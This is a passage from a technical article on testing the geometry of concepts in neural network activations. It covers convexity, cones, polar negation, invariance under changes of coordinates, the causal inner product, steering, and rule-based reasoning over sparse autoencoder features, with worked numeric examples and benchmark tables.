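- Find the polar cone of the instances and look for known non-instances in it. If the network uses polar negation, they lie there, and the network is undecided about points in neither cone.
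- Find the regions for A and B separately, then look for held-out instances of "A and B". If "and" is intersection, they lie in both regions and other examples don't.
- Move an activation across the region's boundary and observe the output. If the network uses the region, behaviour that depends on the concept changes there, while equally long moves inside the region have little effect.

Interpolation and rescaling create artificial points, so these tests need a way to determine whether each point is still an instance of the concept. Tětková and colleagues run the points through the rest of the network and use its classification, which works for classes that the network outputs. For a concept like "striped", a researcher needs a task that the network can perform and whose result depends on stripes. A linear probe can't replace such a task, because the region it accepts is always a half-space,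 which is convex, so every concept would look convex.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two dimensions, h₁ and h₂. The later layers output yes to "Does it fly?" whenever the score h₁ − |h₂| − 1 is at least zero, and yes to "Does it hunt?" whenever h₂ is at least zero. A researcher who doesn't know these formulas has activations for five animals.

| Animal | Activation | Flies | Hunts | Flying score |
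|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | (4, −1) | Yes | No | 2 |
| Eagle | (4, 2) | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Wolf | (2, 3) | No | Yes | −2 |
| Sheep | (2, −3) | No | No | −2 |
| Snake | (−1, 1) | No | Yes | −3 |

Interpolating halfway between the dove and the eagle gives (4, 0.5), which scores 2.5, and the rest of the segment also counts as flying. Interpolating halfway between the wolf and the sheep gives (2, 0), which scores 1, so a point between two flightless animals counts as flying. "Flies" may therefore be convex, but it isn't a half-space.

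Rescaling the dove's activation to a quarter of its length gives (1, −0.25), which has a score of −0.25, so "flies" is not a cone with its apex at the origin. Its apex is at (1, 0). Measured from there, the dove is at (3, −1), and a quarter of that is (0.75, −0.25). In the original coordinates this is (1.75, −0.25), which has a score of 0.5.

The test for negation uses positions measured from the same tip: the eagle is at (3, 2), the wolf at (1, 3), the sheep at (1, −3) and the snake at (−2, 1). The snake lies in the polar cone of the dove and the eagle, because its inner products with them are −7 and −4. The wolf and the sheep lie outside it, because the wolf's inner product with the eagle is 9 and the sheep's with the dove is 6. Polar negation would therefore leave the wolf and the sheep undetermined, but the network firmly answers no for both, so the ordinary complement fits better.

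To test intersection, the researcher has held back a hawk at (5, 1) and an owl at (3, 3), which both fly and hunt. The hawk lies in both regions, but the owl has a flying score of −1, so it falls outside "flies". This error comes from the region for "flies", not from using intersection for "and". The intersection correctly excludes a duck at (8, −1), which flies but doesn't hunt. Adding the two scores instead gives 5 for the duck and 3 for the eagle, so any cut-off that accepts the eagle also accepts the duck.

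An intervention can test whether the network uses its region for "flies" to answer a different question. The network also answers "Could it reach a remote island?", with yes whenever h₁ is at least 3. For all five animals, this matches its answer about flying. Moving the dove to (4, −4) takes it out of the "flies" region, but the island answer stays yes. If the dove is moved to (2.5, −1) instead, it stays in the region, but the island answer becomes no. The network therefore doesn't use the region to answer the island question, although the five animals alone suggest that it does.

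### What a change of coordinates preserves

Two networks can give identical outputs with different activations. In a language model, for example, doubling the first coordinate of every token vector and halving the first coordinate of every last-layer activation leaves the inner products between token vectors and activations unchanged, and therefore all the probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch point out that any invertible linear map can be used in the same way, and that the training objective is equal for all the versions because it depends only on the probabilities.

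Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved a converse in *All or None*. If two models assign the same probabilities to every next token, an invertible linear map relates their activations within the subspace that affects the probabilities. Outside that subspace, the activations can differ in any way.

Properties that such maps leave unchanged can be part of what the model computes, but others may come only from how the model is written down.

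- Convexity survives every affine map, meaning a linear map followed by a shift, because the midpoint of two points moves to the midpoint of their images.
- Cones survive every linear map, because three times a vector moves to three times its image. A shift moves the tip away from the origin.
- Polarity survives only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling in general. If v is perpendicular to w, both v and −v lie in the polar cone of the ray through w. A map that keeps polarity must therefore keep every right angle, and only these maps do.

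For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 1) have an inner product of 1, so neither lies in the other's polar cone. Doubling the first coordinate of both gives (2, 2) and (−2, 1), whose inner product is −2, so each now lies in the other's polar cone. Stretching can also change whether a region is convex in the graph sense, because it can change which activations are nearest neighbours. Even a rotation can leave an axis-aligned cone out of line with the axes, so a claim about such cones must also justify the choice of axes.

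Choosing the inner product freely can make almost any negation polar. Suppose a hyperplane through the origin separates a finite set of instances from a finite set of non-instances, with no points on the hyperplane itself. Stretching the space far enough at right angles to the hyperplane puts every non-instance more than 90 degrees from every instance. So if the researcher chooses the inner product after seeing the data, the polar test checks only linear separability.

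It can still fail. Measured from the cone's tip, the vectors for the wolf and the sheep add up to (2, 0), which lies in "flies". If the polar cone of "flies" contained both animals, it would also contain their sum. But no nonzero vector can belong to both a cone and its polar cone, so the polar cone can't contain both animals under any inner product.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that a claim about representations should state which changes of coordinates it is meant to hold under and where in the network it applies. An attention head compares "query" and "key" vectors by their inner products. Applying an invertible map to the queries and a matching map to the keys preserves these products but can change the angles between keys. It also leaves the activations passed between blocks unchanged. A claim based on the angles between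 keys therefore needs a justification beyond the network's output.

### Networks trained on angles

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that this freedom can make the cosine similarities between learned vectors arbitrary, even when their inner products are unique. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem disappears if the model scales its vectors to length 1 during training, as CLIP does. Scaling them after training does not help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed their directions.

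Bouhsine's proof has a gap, because a linear map can keep some unit vectors at length 1 and still change the angle between them. For example, multiplying the first coordinates of (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 leaves both vectors at length 1 but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. The conclusion still holds when the vectors are varied enough. In d dimensions, a linear map that keeps d(d + 1)/2 vectors in general position at length 1 has to be a rotation or reflection. For 512 dimensions that is 131,328 vectors, far fewer than the number of pictures CLIP trained on. Angles in CLIP's output space are therefore well defined, and polar negation is a testable claim there.

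### The causal inner product

Most language models aren't trained on angles, so a researcher has to justify an inner product in some other way. Park, Choe and Veitch base theirs on meaning, calling an inner product causal if it puts independent concepts, such as gender and language, at right angles.

To find one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, learning its value on one concept reveals little about its value on an independent concept. This leads to the formula

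⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. It amounts to the whitening described earlier. The matching formula for activations uses Cov(γ) itself in place of its inverse.

A linear change of coordinates changes the covariance matrix in a way that exactly compensates for the change in the vectors, so all equivalent versions of a model give the same angles. This removes the problem in the previous examples. But whitening activations by their own covariance also has this property and can give different angles, so the requirement about meaning is still needed to choose between the two methods.

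Park, Choe and Veitch tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb forms, plurals and pairs of languages. The vectors for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and most of the exceptions were related concepts, such as different verb forms. When they added the vector for "male to female" to the activation for "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", while the odds of "King" against "king" stayed the same. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found near-perpendicular vectors even for nonsense categories, so such interventions are stronger evidence than the angles.

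The causal inner product has weaknesses as a basis for polar negation. It covers only the last layer, and it isn't unique, because the requirement leaves d numbers free in d dimensions. Park, Choe and Veitch say they have no principle for choosing these numbers. The choice doesn't affect right angles between independent concepts, but it does affect polarity. For example, if two such concepts lie along the axes, (1, 1) and (−1, 0.5) have an inner product of −0.5 when the concepts are weighted equally, but 1 when the second has four times the weight. Axis-aligned cones avoid this problem when their axes are the concept directions, because reweighting the axes leaves their polar cones unchanged.

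The remaining weakness is that the polar cone, used as negation, can include unrelated concepts. If "female" is the ray along its vector, its polar cone includes every vector perpendicular to it, such as the one for "French", so everything French would count as not female. Treating "female" as a half-space avoids this, because its polar cone is only the opposite ray.

One kind of polarity needs no choice of inner product, because the softmax formula already pairs activations with token vectors. For a set of activations, a researcher can find the pairs of tokens (y, y′) for which y is never more likely than y′, meaning that λ·(γ(y) − γ(y′)) ≤ 0 for every activation λ in the set. These pairs are the same in every equivalent version of the model, but they show which words a concept excludes, not which activations count as its negation.

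### Two kinds of "between"

Affine maps preserve convexity, but whether a region is convex still depends on what counts as a straight line. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) compares two paths between activations. The first is the ordinary straight line. The second follows a straight line between the average token vectors that the two activations predict, and it is usually curved in activation space.

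Suppose one text leads to "Paris" with probability 0.60, "Berlin" with 0.01 and "the" with 0.39, and another text swaps the figures for the two cities. At the ordinary midpoint, each token's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its two values, so "the" rises to 0.72 and each city gets 0.14. The other path behaves like an average of the two distributions, giving each city about 0.31 and "the" 0.39.

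The ordinary midpoint therefore acts like "and", favouring what fits both ends, while the other midpoint acts like "or". In CLIP, the ordinary midpoint of "a black dog" and "a white dog" gave a much higher probability to a picture of a black-and-white dog than either caption did. Anyone reporting an interpolation test has to state which path they used. A midpoint that passes the test may be an instance of what the two ends have in common but a poor example of either.

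### How the tests mislead

With 500 examples in general position in 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can perfectly separate them under any of the 2⁵⁰⁰ possible labellings. For each labelling, some stretching of the space would also make it pass the polar test. Random labels usually remain separable until there are about twice as many examples as dimensions, or roughly 8,200 here.

Tight shapes, by contrast, can exclude new instances of a concept. The conic hull of 500 examples spans at most 500 of the 4,096 dimensions, so noise in the other dimensions puts new instances outside it. Comparing hulls with half-spaces therefore requires unseen examples and a tolerance, set in advance, for how far outside the hull an instance can fall.

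*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) measured how many groups of pictures a hyperplane could separate, relative to the number of neurons, when each group received a random yes-or-no label. In trained image networks, this capacity was the same at the pixels as for unstructured points, and it rose to about ten times that level in the last layers. It stayed flat when the pictures were shuffled between groups, which controls for the number of examples, and rose very little in an untrained network with the same architecture, which controls for the architecture.

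If the model normalises activations before the readout, the rescaling test is passed trivially at the last layer, because normalisation undoes the rescaling. In hidden layers, the test is informative only for modest scaling factors. In most transformers, each block adds its output to the activation it received, so multiplying a hidden activation by 1,000 makes the later blocks' additions negligible. The test then shows what the readout would predict from the hidden activation alone. Keeping rescaled activations within the range of lengths that occur for real inputs is safer.

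The method used to extract a concept may impose the geometry that appears in the results. Rocchi and colleagues proved that a dictionary with non-negative weights always yields a cone, and Hindupur and colleagues showed that each design has its own assumptions. A fair test uses the original activations and repeats the extraction on an untrained network. Pictures that contain several concepts complicate the test further. According to *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025), the vector for such a picture can lie outside all of their cones, and opposite vectors may indicate either negation or just dissimilar pictures.

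Results about negation also depend on the choice of non-instances. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) represent each concept as a graded collection of directions. They found that a concept's geometry depends on whether the fit contrasts it with its opposite or with its absence. "Sad" and "not happy" may therefore occupy different parts of activation space, and a test that uses only sad examples as non-instances of "happy" could find polar negation where a test with neutral examples would not.

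Steering with a probe's weights can go wrong. Yao and colleagues explain that a steering vector and a probe change differently under a change of coordinates. If the first coordinate doubles, the step (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1) so that its readings stay the same. Adding the probe's weights to an activation is therefore a different intervention in each coordinate system. When Park, Nief and colleagues did this to turn "cat" into "dog" in a CLIP model, a picture of a cat with a dog temporarily ranked first. Applying the same weights to the average predicted vectors avoided this problem. They proved that this method reaches a given probe reading with the least change to the output distribution.

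### Reasoning with a network and reasoning in it

A geometry can pass many of these tests and still be useful only to the person studying the network. For example, *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) attaches explicit logical rules to the features of a sparse autoencoder.

The system first uses labelled text to find the features that best indicate each concept, and sets a threshold for each. As the language model reads, the system turns the active concepts into true-or-false statements. A separate rule engine then applies rules the user wrote until it can derive nothing new. One rule derives "Golden Gate Bridge" from "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA". Finally, the system steers the model's answer by adding the feature directions for the conclusions to the model's activations.

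The table shows accuracy in percent. In PrOntoQA, the model must decide whether a statement follows from given rules in one, three or five steps. In Rail2Country, it must identify the country whose flag matches the colours of a train. The text either names the colours or describes them indirectly ("coloured like a tomato"). ProverQA contains logic problems in more varied language. The comparison models date from 2024 and early 2025.

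| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, alone / with rules | Gemma 2 9B, alone / with rules | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, one step | 51.0 / 95.0 | 48.5 / 93.5 | 97.3 |
| PrOntoQA, three steps | 50.8 / 95.6 | 47.5 / 93.5 | 74.4 |
| PrOntoQA, five steps | 50.3 / 95.3 | 47.9 / 93.5 | 66.4 |
| Rail2Country, colours named | 41.0 / 74.7 | 35.3 / 93.7 | 82.7 |
| Rail2Country, colours described indirectly | 29.7 / 62.7 | 25.7 / 86.0 | 69.0 |
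| ProverQA, easy | 43.6 / 92.8 | 39.4 / 94.0 | 81.0 |
| ProverQA, medium | 33.6 / 91.0 | 29.8 / 91.4 | 65.4 |
| ProverQA, hard | 36.8 / 70.8 | 25.8 / 69.6 | 46.4 |

The other models' accuracy falls as PrOntoQA requires more steps, but the accuracy with rules doesn't, because Helff and colleagues encode each problem's rules for an engine that makes no mistakes of its own however long the chain is. The remaining errors come from other stages, such as recognising concepts and steering the answer. The results show that activations can supply premises for a logic program, but not that Llama combines those premises itself. Its unaided score on the true-or-false task is about 50%, roughly what guessing would give.

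Rail2Country with indirect descriptions reveals more about the activations, because searching its text for colour words would fail. The features still identified enough colours for Gemma to reach 86.0%.

In a test on harmful text, accuracy also depended on the kind of region. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless text) was 73.4% when each of 14 kinds of harm was represented by one feature, 79.2% by a weighted sum of several features, and 83.0% by a decision tree. A tree can require some features and exclude others, so it can describe regions that no single threshold can. It can also fit more patterns in the training data, but the scores come from separate test examples.

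To show that the network itself reasons, a researcher would remove the engine and change a premise. If the model uses "every dog is an animal", moving an early activation into the region for "dog" should activate "animal" in a later layer and change answers to questions about animals in general. Moving it from "dog" to "cat" should not change those answers. Feucht and colleagues made swaps of this kind between month questions and ordinary sums, and found an addition step that they would not have predicted from the circle of months alone.

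### What a decisive study would contain

A decisive study would apply all five tests to the same concepts in the same layer. Studies can use the same name for different concepts. Lee, Canby and colleagues note that one study of "gender" used pairs such as "king" and "queen", while another looked for gender bias in sentences about nurses. The concepts should include output classes, attributes that cut across classes, and nested pairs such as "dog" and "animal". The examples used for fitting should leave out some combinations, such as red striped things.

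Researchers would fit half-spaces, balls, cones, mixtures of clusters and curves to the same examples, with a similar number of adjustable parameters for each. The non-instances of the concept should include near misses, opposites and neutral cases. They would then compare the results with those for shuffled labels, an untrained network and nonsense categories nested like the real ones. They would choose the origin and the inner product before looking at the test data, and report whether other reasonable choices change the results.

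If negation is polar, the network should neither affirm nor deny a concept when an activation lies between the concept's cone and its polar cone. Moving an activation gradually from the first cone to the second should therefore change the model's answer from "yes" to "can't tell" to "no", provided the model is allowed all three answers. A direct change from "yes" to "no" at the concept's boundary would favour negation as the complement.

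Interventions need controls of the same length that stay within the region, and their end points should resemble activations from real inputs. The study would also need to cover several networks trained from different random starting points. Yao and colleagues argue that when equivalent versions of a model can differ in some geometric property, we can attribute that property to something more general than one set of weights only if it recurs across training runs.
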